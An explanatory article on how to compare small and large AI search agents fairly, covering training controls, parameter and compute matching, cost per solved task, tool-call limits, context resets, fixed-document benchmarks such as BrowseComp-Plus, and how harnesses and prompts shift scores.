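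Comparing a model before and after training doesn't show which part of the training caused a gain. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a version with random rewards as a control, and the version trained with real rewards did better.

Reinforcement learning still helped when the original Qwen3-8B, rather than the stronger OpenAI models, wrote and applied the grading criteria during training. With Qwen3-8B, 1,000 steps added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the OpenAI models.

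The pipeline also affects the comparison with large models. GPT-5, which had served as the teacher, averaged 51.3 on long reports in the DR Tulu pipeline, 14.3 points below the 8-billion-parameter student. With OpenAI's own search, GPT-5 averaged 65.8, almost the same as the student's 65.6, though Shao and colleagues saved money by using only 100 questions for this setup on two of the four benchmarks. The student may depend on the pipeline too, since its developers say on its Hugging Face page that it won't work well outside the software they trained it with.

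To test the model on unfamiliar material, Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts to write 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. The trained model beat its backbone on every measure, including how well its sources supported its claims. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro included the correct final answer more often. Ai2's announcement of the model, *DR Tulu* (2025), attributes this to differences in the models' underlying capacity. That explanation is plausible, but none of these tests separates the effect of capacity from that of training.

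### Giving the larger model the same training

Comparing a trained small model with its backbone can show that training helped, but showing that small models can match large ones requires training the large model too. The untrained Qwen3.5-27B tied with the trained 9-billion model on WebArena. If it also gained 10.5 points from the same data, it would reach 52.0%, slightly above the teacher. A smaller gain seems more likely, since the student learns by copying the teacher, but any gain would put it ahead of the 9-billion model.

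In the FORT-Searcher results, a trained 4-billion-parameter model beat a larger model on BrowseComp only when the larger one was untrained. The small model scored 74.4%, against 62.9% for untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but the larger model scored 83.3% after the same training. Some of that 8.9-point lead came from the larger model's newer generation, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is from the same generation as the small model, also beat it, scoring 79.8% after training on the same data.

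Training doesn't help models of every size equally, so nobody can calculate a larger model's missing score from a smaller model's gain. Training on the same data reduced the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B from 4.2 points to 0.8 on BrowseComp but increased it from 5.1 to 5.6 on WideSearch. In the WebArena study, the gap widened because the 4-billion-parameter model gained 11.1 points and the 2-billion-parameter one gained 6.1. A very small model may be unable to learn much from the recordings, while a strong one may have little left to learn from them.

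FORT-Searcher's largest model also came close to its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaging 82.0 across the four benchmarks compared with the teacher's 83.2. It scored higher on Xbench-DeepSearch and lower on the other three. This is good evidence that a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model can search about as well as a leading open model used as released. It doesn't show that the leading model's extra size no longer helps, because Deng and colleagues did not train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same questions. Outside researchers with enough computing power could run that experiment on an open-weight model.

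## Matching models by size, compute and cost

Two agents with the same harness and training set can still use very different amounts of compute to answer a question. Papers on small agents usually express this difference as a ratio of total parameters, which is easy to look up but often not the figure that matters. Researchers can match models on any of the quantities below, but models that match on one may differ widely on another.

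| Quantity | Rough formula | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, $N$ | all the weights | memory needed to load the model |
| Active parameters, $N_a$ | weights used per token | arithmetic per token |
| Training compute | $6N_aD$, for $D$ training tokens | one-off cost of making the model |
| Inference compute | $2N_aT$, for $T$ tokens processed | hardware time per question |
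| Tool calls | searches, page visits and clicks | search fees and waiting time |
| Dollars per solved task | total spending ÷ tasks solved | the user's budget |

### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models have different total and active parameter counts because they send each token through only a few of their blocks of weights. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a StepFun model that has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. All 196 billion still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different ones. StepFun kept the total under 200 billion so that the model could run on a workstation with 128 GB of memory, enough for about five bits per parameter.

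A model with more total parameters can use less compute per token than a smaller one. *FALCA* (2026), which presents a 4-billion-parameter search agent, lists four rivals with 30 to 32 billion parameters as large-scale agents and treats two 4-billion-parameter rivals as the closest match. One of the large agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than a 4-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights, although it needs several times as much memory.

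Models with similar total parameter counts can differ widely in active parameters. Gemma-4-31B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion, so grouping them as "30B-class" models would hide a tenfold difference in arithmetic per token. On the Korean questions of K-BrowseComp, Lee and colleagues reported scores of 23.3% for Gemma and 12.0% for Qwen. The models come from different developers, so the gap in scores may have nothing to do with active parameters.

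### Where the compute formulas come from

For each token, a model multiplies a number by each of its $N_a$ active parameters and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so processing $T$ tokens takes about $2N_aT$ operations. Training also computes how each parameter should change, which takes about $4N_a$ more operations per token, for a total of about $6N_a$.

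Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, give enough detail to try the formulas on a real case. They took a base model with 106 billion total and 12 billion active parameters and trained it at Amazon for chat, mathematics, coding and search. The supervised stage went through 44.5 billion tokens three times:

$$6 \times (12\times10^{9}) \times (44.5\times10^{9}) \times 3 \approx 9.6\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

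The later reinforcement learning for search ran for 40 steps of 512 attempts each. The model had to generate each attempt before learning from it, so training took about $8N_a$ operations per token. If the attempts were 30,000 to 100,000 tokens long, the typical range Chang and colleagues mention, this stage took between $0.6\times10^{20}$ and $2\times10^{20}$ operations, roughly 50 to 160 times fewer than the supervised stage. The reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp score from 34.2% to 37.2%.

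These formulas leave out search fees, the model that judges the attempts and the time GPUs spend waiting for web pages, so they don't give the full cost.

### Why long searches cost so much

A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the harness sends it the whole history again each time. If the prompt has $p$ tokens and each turn adds $a$ tokens, the model reads this many tokens over $n$ turns:

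$$T_{\text{read}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(p+(t-1)a\bigr) = np + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

The last term grows with the square of the number of turns. With a 2,000-token prompt and 3,000 new tokens per turn, a model reads 3.8 million tokens over a 50-turn search, even though the history is only about 150,000 tokens long at the end. Over 100 turns, it reads 15 million tokens, four times as many.

Caching removes most of this work. The server saves its intermediate results for the text it has already processed and computes only the new part on each turn. Over the 50-turn search, it then processes about 150,000 tokens, 25 times fewer than without caching. Model providers often charge less for cached tokens. If they charged a tenth of the normal price, the search would cost about a seventh as much as without caching.

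A cache is valid only up to the first change in the text. If the harness deletes or summarises an old web page near the start of the history, the server must reprocess everything after that point. Shortening the history can therefore raise costs for a turn or two, until the cache builds up again.

Even with a cache, the model compares each new token with earlier ones, and the $2N_a$ rule leaves out this work. Developers can reduce it through the model's design. In three of every four layers, StepFun's model compares each new token with only the last 512 tokens. Tests in *Step 3.5 Flash* on a smaller model, with histories of 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, showed that using all earlier tokens in every layer would multiply this work by 2.7 to 2.9. Two models with the same number of active parameters can therefore need different amounts of compute on long searches.

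### A 4-billion-parameter agent and a 397-billion-parameter model

Wiggers announced DR-Tulu2-4B, an open research agent from Ai2 with 4 billion parameters, in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026). *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) reports that it averages 49.3 across ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent. Qwen3.5-397B, a general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues describe as "nearly 100×" the size of theirs, is only 0.9 points ahead of DR-Tulu2-4B.

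The 100-fold difference in parameter count also holds for memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DR-Tulu2-4B take up 4 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop, while those of the Qwen model take up 397 GB and need a server with several GPUs.

It is far too large for arithmetic. Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HYBRIDRESEARCHER*, give the larger model's full name as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, where "A17B" conventionally means 17 billion active parameters. The ratio of inference compute is then

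$$\frac{2 \times 17 \times T_{\text{large}}}{2 \times 4 \times T_{\text{small}}} = 4.25 \times \frac{T_{\text{large}}}{T_{\text{small}}}$$

If both models process the same number of tokens, the small one uses about a quarter of the arithmetic. But the two use about the same amount if the large model finishes in 200,000 tokens and the small one needs 850,000. This could easily happen, because small search agents may make up for weaker judgement by searching more. Chen and colleagues found that training with a weaker search tool made their agent search more persistently and raised its accuracy on the live web.

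How useful each ratio is also depends on who runs the model. A company that serves thousands of people at once can spread the cost of the 397 GB of memory across them, so its costs follow the amount of computation more closely. Someone who runs the model alone has to pay for all of that memory.

### Reading the accuracy-against-cost chart

Chen and colleagues also plot average accuracy against API cost, which is the fees per question for using models and services over the internet. Cost is more informative than a ratio of sizes because it reflects both how large each agent is and how much it does. The horizontal axis runs from $0 to $0.25, and better agents are higher and further left. A shaded region marks the combinations of accuracy and cost that no rival beats on both.

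Qwen3.5-397B is 0.9 points more accurate than DR-Tulu2-4B on average across ten benchmarks, so cost is the only reason to choose the smaller model. For most users, a large saving would outweigh a difference that small. For someone who needs an agent for one kind of work, the scores for that work are more useful than the average. Chen and colleagues trained DR-Tulu2-4B on general web search, financial filings and scientific literature, so it may score below its average on other subjects.

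The chart shows the cost per question, whether or not the answer is correct. Dividing that by accuracy gives the cost per correct answer. Suppose one agent costs $0.05 per question and gets 25% right, while another costs $0.08 and gets 50% right. The first costs less per question but more per correct answer ($0.20 versus $0.16). The conversion hardly affects the comparison between DR-Tulu2-4B and Qwen3.5-397B because their accuracies are close.

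Prices are a poor guide to compute when one side is a commercial product. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, a later version of the paper on the original DR Tulu, describes that 8-billion-parameter agent as 1,000 times cheaper per query than OpenAI's Deep Research. That figure matters to a customer choosing between the two, but OpenAI sets a price that has to cover more than the computing for one query, so Deep Research may use far less than 1,000 times as much compute.

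### Who pays for training

A price per question leaves out the cost of training, which can be large if few people use the model. If training and data cost $F$ dollars, the model answers $Q$ questions over its lifetime, each question costs $c$ to run and a share $s$ of the answers are right, then

$$\text{dollars per solved task} = \frac{F/Q + c}{s}$$

Chen and colleagues' search fees show how much $Q$ matters. Training an agent on the live web would have cost $4,548 in search fees, because each attempt can require hundreds of searches. They instead built a searchable local collection of web pages, which reduced the fees to $17.52 and the average wait for results from 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8. Accuracy on the live web rose from 27.5% before training to 38.2% after training with the local collection, and to 35.4% after training on the live web.

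The $4,548 training cost is $4.55 per question when spread over 1,000 questions, 18 times the highest cost on the chart. Over a million questions, it is less than half a cent per question. Training costs therefore matter much more to a company that trains an agent for a few hundred internal queries than to a popular service, for which they are almost negligible.

GPU time can be a much larger expense. The supervised stage of Rufus-Air used 512 GPUs for 13 days, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $480,000. Only part of this should be counted as the cost of training the model to search, because most of the data was for other skills.

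Teacher data also costs money, and the team that uses it may not be the one that paid for it. Chang and colleagues had no teacher model of their own, but they used 17 public datasets, many of which contain answers that other teams had paid to generate with models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. DR-Tulu2-4B learned without a teacher's recordings, although Chen and colleagues used a research agent to write its training questions.

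Yoon and colleagues generated their own teacher data for a 4-billion-parameter agent that combines web searches with database queries. In an early version of the data, 79.5% of the teacher attempts that passed the usual correctness checks never made a substantial database query, so they were useless for teaching the agent to combine the two.

One of the teacher models was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. After training, the student beat it by 8.3 points on a 120-question test that counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The student costs less to run than this teacher, but training it this way depended on first building and running the larger model.

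Which training costs to include depends on who is using the model. Someone who downloads a finished open-weight model pays for none of its training. A company that fine-tunes its own agent pays for the fine-tuning and any teacher data, but not for training the backbone. A customer of a closed model pays a share of its training costs through the price. Comparing that price with the cost of running a downloaded model therefore counts training costs only for the closed model.

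### How many tool calls to allow

Tool calls are the easiest budget to equalise, but the same limit can still favour some agents. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested this with 12 systems on 400 questions from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one short document for each query, so that they could control how reliable the documents were. They allowed each system up to 100 calls, then recalculated the results for lower limits.

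Rankings by correct answers became reasonably stable only after about 50 calls. At lower limits, agents that needed only a few searches had already reached their final scores, while more thorough agents had run out of calls. The number may not apply to ordinary search tools, which return several results per call.

Even with a limit of 100 calls, GPT-5-mini at its highest reasoning setting ran out of calls on 32% of questions when all the documents were reliable. It answered 63% correctly overall, compared with 81% at medium effort, but it was right on more than 90% of the questions it finished. The unfinished questions were probably harder, so its score without a limit is hard to estimate, but the limit caused at least part of its low ranking.

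Rousseau and colleagues also estimated costs with a formula from earlier work. For a run with $g$ generated tokens, $x$ input tokens and $k$ searches,

$$\text{cost} = g + 0.25x + 500k$$

The weights reflect typical prices, so a search costs as much as 500 generated tokens. The last column below shows the total cost divided by the number of correct answers, for runs with reliable documents.

| System | Correct (%) | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
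|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine, 3B | 67 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 80 | 2,800 | 3,500 |
| DR-Tulu, 8B | 59 | 10,600 | 17,800 |
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 73 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 83 | 6,500 | 7,800 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63 | 34,300 | 54,300 |

AutoRefine has the lowest cost per correct answer, but it fails on a third of the questions. Moving GPT-5-nano from low to medium effort adds 10 correct answers per 100 questions, and each extra correct answer costs about 53,000 units. Whether the extra answers are worth that cost depends on the value of a correct answer, which cost per correct answer doesn't measure.

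The formula also gives a token from a 3-billion-parameter model the same weight as one from GPT-5-mini. It is useful for comparing different settings of one model, but comparing models of different sizes requires multiplying the tokens by active parameters or actual prices. Rousseau and colleagues call the formula a reference point and note that a local search tool would need a different weight.

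When Rousseau and colleagues made the search results irrelevant, false or visibly untrustworthy, the average cost per correct answer rose from 18,100 to 75,700. A cost per solved task therefore applies only to the search service used in the test.

K-BrowseComp limits models to ten searches, far fewer than the number at which rankings stabilized in *DeepStress*. The limit is also below the median of 14 to 33 searches per question that Liu and Zhu's agents made. Lee and colleagues kept it because it was the default in their testing software and gave every model the same allowance. It probably favors models that choose a few queries well over those that search persistently.

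The search limit may not have caused the low scores on K-BrowseComp, because its questions also differ from BrowseComp's. Lee and colleagues also saw some models stop searching too early, which a higher limit would not fix. Running the same 300 questions again with a limit of 50 searches would separate the effect of the limit from the difficulty of the questions.

Work per correct answer is another way to judge whether an agent improved or simply searched more. In the Rufus-Air tests, reinforcement learning for search raised the average number of tool-call turns on BrowseComp from 70.6 to 75.3. Accuracy also rose, so the number of turns per correct answer stayed about the same, at 206 before and 202 after.

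The final search agent used almost four-fifths of its turns on questions it got wrong, averaging 92.0 turns on those and 42.5 on the ones it got right. Accuracy was 88% for searches that ended within 25 turns and below 30% for those that took more than 50. Stopping every search at 50 turns would save a lot of money, but the agent would miss the questions it now solves after that point.

### Clearing the context and starting again

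When a long search fills the model's context window, the harness has to remove something or stop. StepFun compared several ways of handling this on 200 BrowseComp questions. The harness could replace the old history with a summary, keep only the beginning and the most recent turns, or delete everything except the question and start again (discard-all). In a multi-agent version, a main agent divided the task among several others that worked in parallel. The last column divides the steps per question by the accuracy.

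| Method | Correct (%) | Steps per question | Steps per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context management | 49.5 | 86 | 174 |
| Summary | 57.0 | 131 | 230 |
| Keep the beginning and recent turns | 58.0 | 244 | 421 |
| Discard-all | 66.0 | 302 | 458 |
| Multi-agent | 68.5 | 721 | 1,053 |

StepFun concludes that these methods turn extra computation into accuracy. The methods that took more steps did solve more questions, but the gain per extra step varied widely. Keeping the beginning and recent turns took 113 more steps per question than summarising and solved only two more of the 200 questions. Discard-all took a further 58 steps per question and solved another 16. Agents appear to benefit from a fresh start as well as from more steps, perhaps because it frees them from a wrong idea formed early in the search.

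Steps also vary in cost, because later steps involve reading a longer history. If each step adds 3,000 tokens, 86 steps would roughly fill the model's 256,000-token window, and rereading the history at every step would add up to about 11 million tokens. For its full BrowseComp run, StepFun cleared the history whenever it reached 72,000 tokens, or about every 24 steps at that rate. With the same threshold, 302 steps would also involve reading about 11 million tokens. Discard-all might therefore cost no more than a single long search without caching. Caching removes most of the rereading, so discard-all would then cost about three and a half times as much as the single search.

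Researchers disagree about whether a score with restarts should count as a model's normal score. Chang and colleagues argue that restarting with discard-all gives the model repeated independent attempts, and they count it as extra inference compute. To measure only the search skill gained from training, they allow one attempt with at most 200 tool calls. They name DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 as releases whose reported BrowseComp scores used restarts.

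StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* similarly likens discard-all to pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. But the paper also uses discard-all, with up to 1,000 steps per question, to get its headline BrowseComp score of 69.0%, and cites that score as part of its evidence that the model is on a par with leading closed models.

Discard-all is less generous than pass@k. Calculating pass@k requires the answer key to check whether any attempt was right, whereas an agent using discard-all has to decide for itself when to stop and submits only one answer. A user who ran the agent for the same number of steps would get that answer too, so it is reasonable to report the score as a measure of what the system can do.

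Chang and colleagues are right, however, that such a score doesn't isolate the model's skill. An agent with a dozen restarts may beat one with a single attempt even if it would lose under equal conditions. But a single-attempt score doesn't isolate the model's skill either, because it can also depend heavily on the harness. Their own method gives the agent a scratchpad for recording findings, and turning this off lowered the BrowseComp score by 10.7 points.

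Giving each agent the same total budget per question, in dollars or operations, would settle most of the dispute. Developers could use it for one long search, many restarts or a team of agents, and restarts would be worthwhile only if they improved scores more than other uses of the same budget. Until such tests become common, papers should report scores with and without restarts, along with the number of steps or tokens for each.

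### Choosing what to match

The right quantity to match depends on the purpose of the comparison.

| Question | What to hold equal | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent works best on a particular computer? | available memory | accuracy and speed |
| Does a training method work? | backbone, harness, tool calls and tokens | accuracy before and after |
| Does a larger model search better? | training data and harness | accuracy at several levels of inference compute |
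| Which service should a company buy? | tasks and acceptable error rate | dollars per solved task, including any training the company pays for |

Someone who wants to keep private data on a laptop can fit DR-Tulu2-4B on it but not Qwen3.5-397B, so the 100-fold difference in parameter count is the relevant comparison for that purpose. Judging whether small models search more efficiently requires the number of tokens each model used instead.

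Comparisons of models of different sizes need several budgets, because even a careful match at one budget doesn't show how the models rank at others. The results from *DeepStress* suggest that one model may lead at 10 tool calls and another at 100.

The cost of mistakes can also change which model is cheaper for a buyer. Suppose a small agent costs $0.02 per question and gets 50% right, while a large one costs $0.10 and gets 60% right. The small agent costs $0.04 per solved task and the large one about $0.17. But if each wrong answer costs the company another $1 in staff time, the small agent costs $1.04 per solved task and the large one about $0.83.

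## Experiments with fixed documents and with changed harnesses

Two search agents can get different scores because they found different pages. Chen and colleagues ruled this out with BrowseComp-Plus, released in 2025 and presented at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026. Every agent searches the same 100,195 stored documents, and the tester chooses the retriever, the program that selects documents for each query. Researchers can then change the model, retriever or harness while keeping the rest the same.

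### Building a collection around the questions

BrowseComp contains only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find the pages that connect them. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to search the web for supporting evidence. The model returned a table that paired each clue with a web address and the relevant text.

o3 gave no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. For another 137, Chen and colleagues couldn't download at least one of the pages, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen university students checked the remaining 1,005 questions, which took more than 400 hours. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.

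After the rejections, 830 questions remained. The rejected ones include 42 that depended on distances in Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous answers. In another, the original writer had confused someone who wrote a book with a person of the same name who returned to acting.

A collection of only supporting pages would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added distractors. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and used the Google results for those queries. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 distractors.

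Testers who control the index can also remove documents, which they can't do on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all the evidence documents from BrowseComp-Plus to see how agents behave when searching can't find the answer.

### Changing the retriever and the model separately

Chen and colleagues ran each model with at least two retrievers. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the query words they contain. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts the query and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents with the lists most similar to the query's, so it can match "doctor" with "physician". Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

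| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 6.0 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

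Every model ran with both retrievers, so the table shows the separate effects of changing the retriever and changing the model. The stronger retriever added 20.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 14.2 for GPT-5. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41.3 points with BM25 and 34.7 with the stronger retriever. Starting from GPT-4.1 with BM25, making both changes added 55.5 points, 6.6 fewer than the sum of the gains from making each change alone, so a better retriever and a better model partly substitute for each other.

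The retriever can also change which model scores highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BM25 as the retriever but lost to both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Fixing the documents and the retriever makes a comparison repeatable, but the result may still hold only for that retriever.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. People checked the other 6.5% and confirmed that the documents were sufficient. GPT-4.1's low scores therefore came mainly from failing to find the evidence rather than from errors in reasoning.

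Smaller improvements to the search tools also raised scores. A tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1 from 35.4% to 43.6%. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B re-sorted the top 20 results before the agent saw them, which raised GPT-4.1 to 47.1% and the much smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B from 34.6% to 40.2%. A paper that gave re-sorted results only to GPT-OSS-20B could report that this model beats GPT-4.1 by almost 5 points. With the same tools, GPT-4.1 scores higher, by 0.8 points without re-sorting and 6.9 points with it.

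### A search specialist and a general model of the same size

Search-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B look like a matched pair. Both have 32 billion parameters, but only Search-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning for search. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, both scored 10.36%, or 86 of the 830 questions. With the four other retrievers that Chen and colleagues tried on this pair, Search-R1 led by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

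The tie between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of search training, because they differ in other ways. Search-R1 started from an older Qwen model, so its training may have made up for a weaker backbone. It also ran with the prompt from its own training, while every other model used a common one. The tie is still useful to someone choosing between the two finished models.

Both models also stopped after fewer than two searches per question on average, while GPT-5 made more than 20. Results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that stopping this early lowers scores considerably. At low reasoning effort, it made 1.9 searches per question and scored 13.4%. At high effort, it made 23.9 searches and scored 34.6%, though it also did more reasoning. Training that improves individual queries may do little for questions like these if the agent stops after one or two searches.

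Later experiments with a single backbone give clearer evidence that training helps on BrowseComp-Plus. *CAFE* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exact-match score from 4.4% to 7.7%. Yoon and colleagues found a larger gain with their agent, HybridResearcher. Its backbone, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 36.5% over eight attempts per question, and the trained agent averaged 50.6%.

HybridResearcher had a smaller gain on the original BrowseComp, from 29.6% to 38.9%. The two tests used different tools and shared only some questions, so it isn't clear whether the live web reduced the gain. Even the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored more than three times as high on BrowseComp-Plus as Search-R1-32B had. The harnesses differed, but much of that gap probably reflects progress in small models, and the Search-R1 result shouldn't be used to judge current search specialists.

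### A weak retriever or weak settings

The retriever comparison has a weakness of its own, because nobody had tuned BM25 for this collection. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, adjusted it and built a new harness around it. GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% it had scored with Qwen3-Embedding-8B in the original harness. (Hsu and colleagues regraded the original runs with another judge model, which is why these baselines are 2 to 3 points higher than in the table above.)

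BM25 scores a document by adding up a value for each word in the query:

$$\text{score}(t,d)=\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\bar L}\right)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word $t$ appears in the document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar L$ is the average document length, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words. The setting $b$ determines how strongly the formula corrects for length, and $k_1$ determines how much repetition counts. In a document of average length, a word that appears 20 times counts 1.9 times as much as a word that appears once if $k_1=1$, but 11.6 times as much if $k_1=25$.

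Hsu and colleagues used $k_1=25$ and $b=1$. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words, so one mention of a name may be incidental, and repeated mentions are a better sign that the document is about that person. They report that tuning improved accuracy by 18.0% over the default settings.

The original harness gave the agent five documents, and the agent had to search again if none helped. Pi-Serini shows it five excerpts but also lets it page through up to 1,000 ranked results and open any document. With Pi-Serini and BM25, GPT-5.2 scored 70.5%. Another team had reported 45.1% for GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B in a different harness.

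The 14-point advantage over BM25 that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen3-Embedding-8B with GPT-5 clearly depended on BM25's settings and on the harness. But these results don't establish that BM25 is as good, because Hsu and colleagues did not run Qwen3-Embedding-8B in Pi-Serini, where it might have gained as much from the deeper results.

### The same models in three harnesses

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) held the model fixed and changed the harness. It ran three models in three harnesses in November 2026, with the same questions, documents, passage index and judge within each comparison.

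| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch harness (%) | OpenResearcher harness (%) | CORE harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7 | 80.7 | 87.1 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.7 | 79.9 | 80.1 |

The harnesses differ mainly in how much text they put into the agent's context:

- The Tongyi harness returns the opening of each matching passage, up to 512 tokens. To read further, the agent asks a separate model, GPT-5.1, for a summary of the document.
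- OpenResearcher returns snippets of at most 180 characters, and the agent opens documents and searches within them.
- CORE finds passages of up to 1,024 tokens and returns only the most relevant part of each. It replaces text the agent has already seen with a short reference.

With Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B as the agent, a search call returned about 15,300 tokens in the Tongyi harness and 1,700 in CORE. The agent made about five search calls per question in the Tongyi harness and 20 in CORE.

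Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, a specialist, got its lowest score in the Tongyi harness, its developer's own. One possible reason is that Vuong and colleagues had changed the harness, adapting it to stored documents and supplying their own summarising model. They also tried a version that indexed whole documents instead of passages, but it did slightly worse, at 63.1%. Another possibility is that the Tongyi harness is worse than the others, and that the model had learned to search well enough to benefit from a better one.

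CORE's higher scores come partly from better handling of text and partly from an additional model that re-ranks the search results, which the other two harnesses lack. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B scored 62.6% with a basic search tool, 70.8% after adding re-ranking and shorter snippets, and 80.1% after also adding tools for managing the context.

The same model had scored 52.2% in Liu and Zhu's harness, which rejected the lists of queries that Tongyi DeepResearch tends to send. The retrievers and judges also differed, so the harness doesn't account for the whole 28-point difference.

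On BrowseComp-Plus, the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B beat the specialist in all three harnesses, by 12.1, 0.8 and 7.0 points. The agreement across harnesses makes the ranking more convincing than a single test would. However, Qwen3.8-27B is newer, so its lead is weak evidence about the value of specialised training. The ranking was less stable on BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has 232 questions and about 6 million articles. There, Qwen3.8-27B led by more than 5 points in two harnesses and trailed by 1.3 points, or three questions, in OpenResearcher's harness.

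### A headline lead as large as the harness effect

Yoon and colleagues also compared harnesses on the 120-question, eight-attempt test where HybridResearcher beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by 8.3 points. They ran three models without further training in their own harness and in two open-source ones, smolagents and MiroFlow.

| Model | HybridResearcher's harness (%) | smolagents (%) | MiroFlow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
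| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 52.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 60.8 |

Changing the harness changed the 397-billion-parameter model's score by 8.3 points, the same size as the trained 4-billion-parameter model's lead over it. Yoon and colleagues compared the two in the harness where the large model did best. Using its MiroFlow score instead would have doubled the lead to 16.7 points.

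The trained model's dependence on its harness is harder to judge because the harness comparison includes only its untrained backbone. The trained model scored 60.8% in the harness that Yoon and colleagues used to collect its training examples and run its reinforcement learning. If it lost more than 8.3 points in smolagents or MiroFlow, it would score below the large model's best score.

Other studies have found larger harness effects. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a preregistered comparison of five models in three harnesses, in which changing the harness shifted the same model's GAIA score by up to 28 points. It also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses.

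### A search habit tied to one prompt

A fine-tuned model may do badly in an unfamiliar harness because it has tied what it learned to the wording of its training prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied this in *CHART* (September 2026) using one habit, parallel search, in which an agent sends several queries at once instead of waiting for the result of each. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning and allowed it five turns of up to five calls each. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so the model adopted parallel search only if it helped.

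After training with a single system prompt, the model searched in parallel on 91% of turns under that prompt, 45% under prompts that asked for parallel search or described it as part of an agent's routine, and 2% under prompts that left the strategy more open. The model could still search in parallel but rarely did so without familiar wording.

Accuracy also depended on the prompt. The model answered 51.3% of 150 questions correctly with its training prompt, but averaged 40.6% on the same questions across 12 unfamiliar prompts. Its untrained backbone averaged 35.8% across those 12, so a test using only unfamiliar prompts would show a gain from training of 4.8 points.

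Training on all 33 prompts at once didn't solve the problem, because each prompt got too few attempts for the model to learn to search in parallel. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and learns from differences in their rewards. With only a few prompts, the model soon searches in parallel on almost every attempt, so there is no contrast between attempts to learn from.

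CHART instead trains on a few prompts at a time. Once the model searches in parallel on at least 85% of turns under one prompt, CHART replaces that prompt with another under which the model does so only some of the time. The version trained on three prompts at a time searched in parallel on 89% of turns under the 12 unfamiliar prompts and answered 51.3% of questions correctly.

But parallel search can't explain all of that accuracy. A model trained on three unchanging prompts reached 49.6% on the same test while searching in parallel on only 2% of turns. CHART's advantage was clearer on a shopping task with a different search tool, where it scored 43.7%, compared with 38.1% for the best model trained on unchanging prompts.

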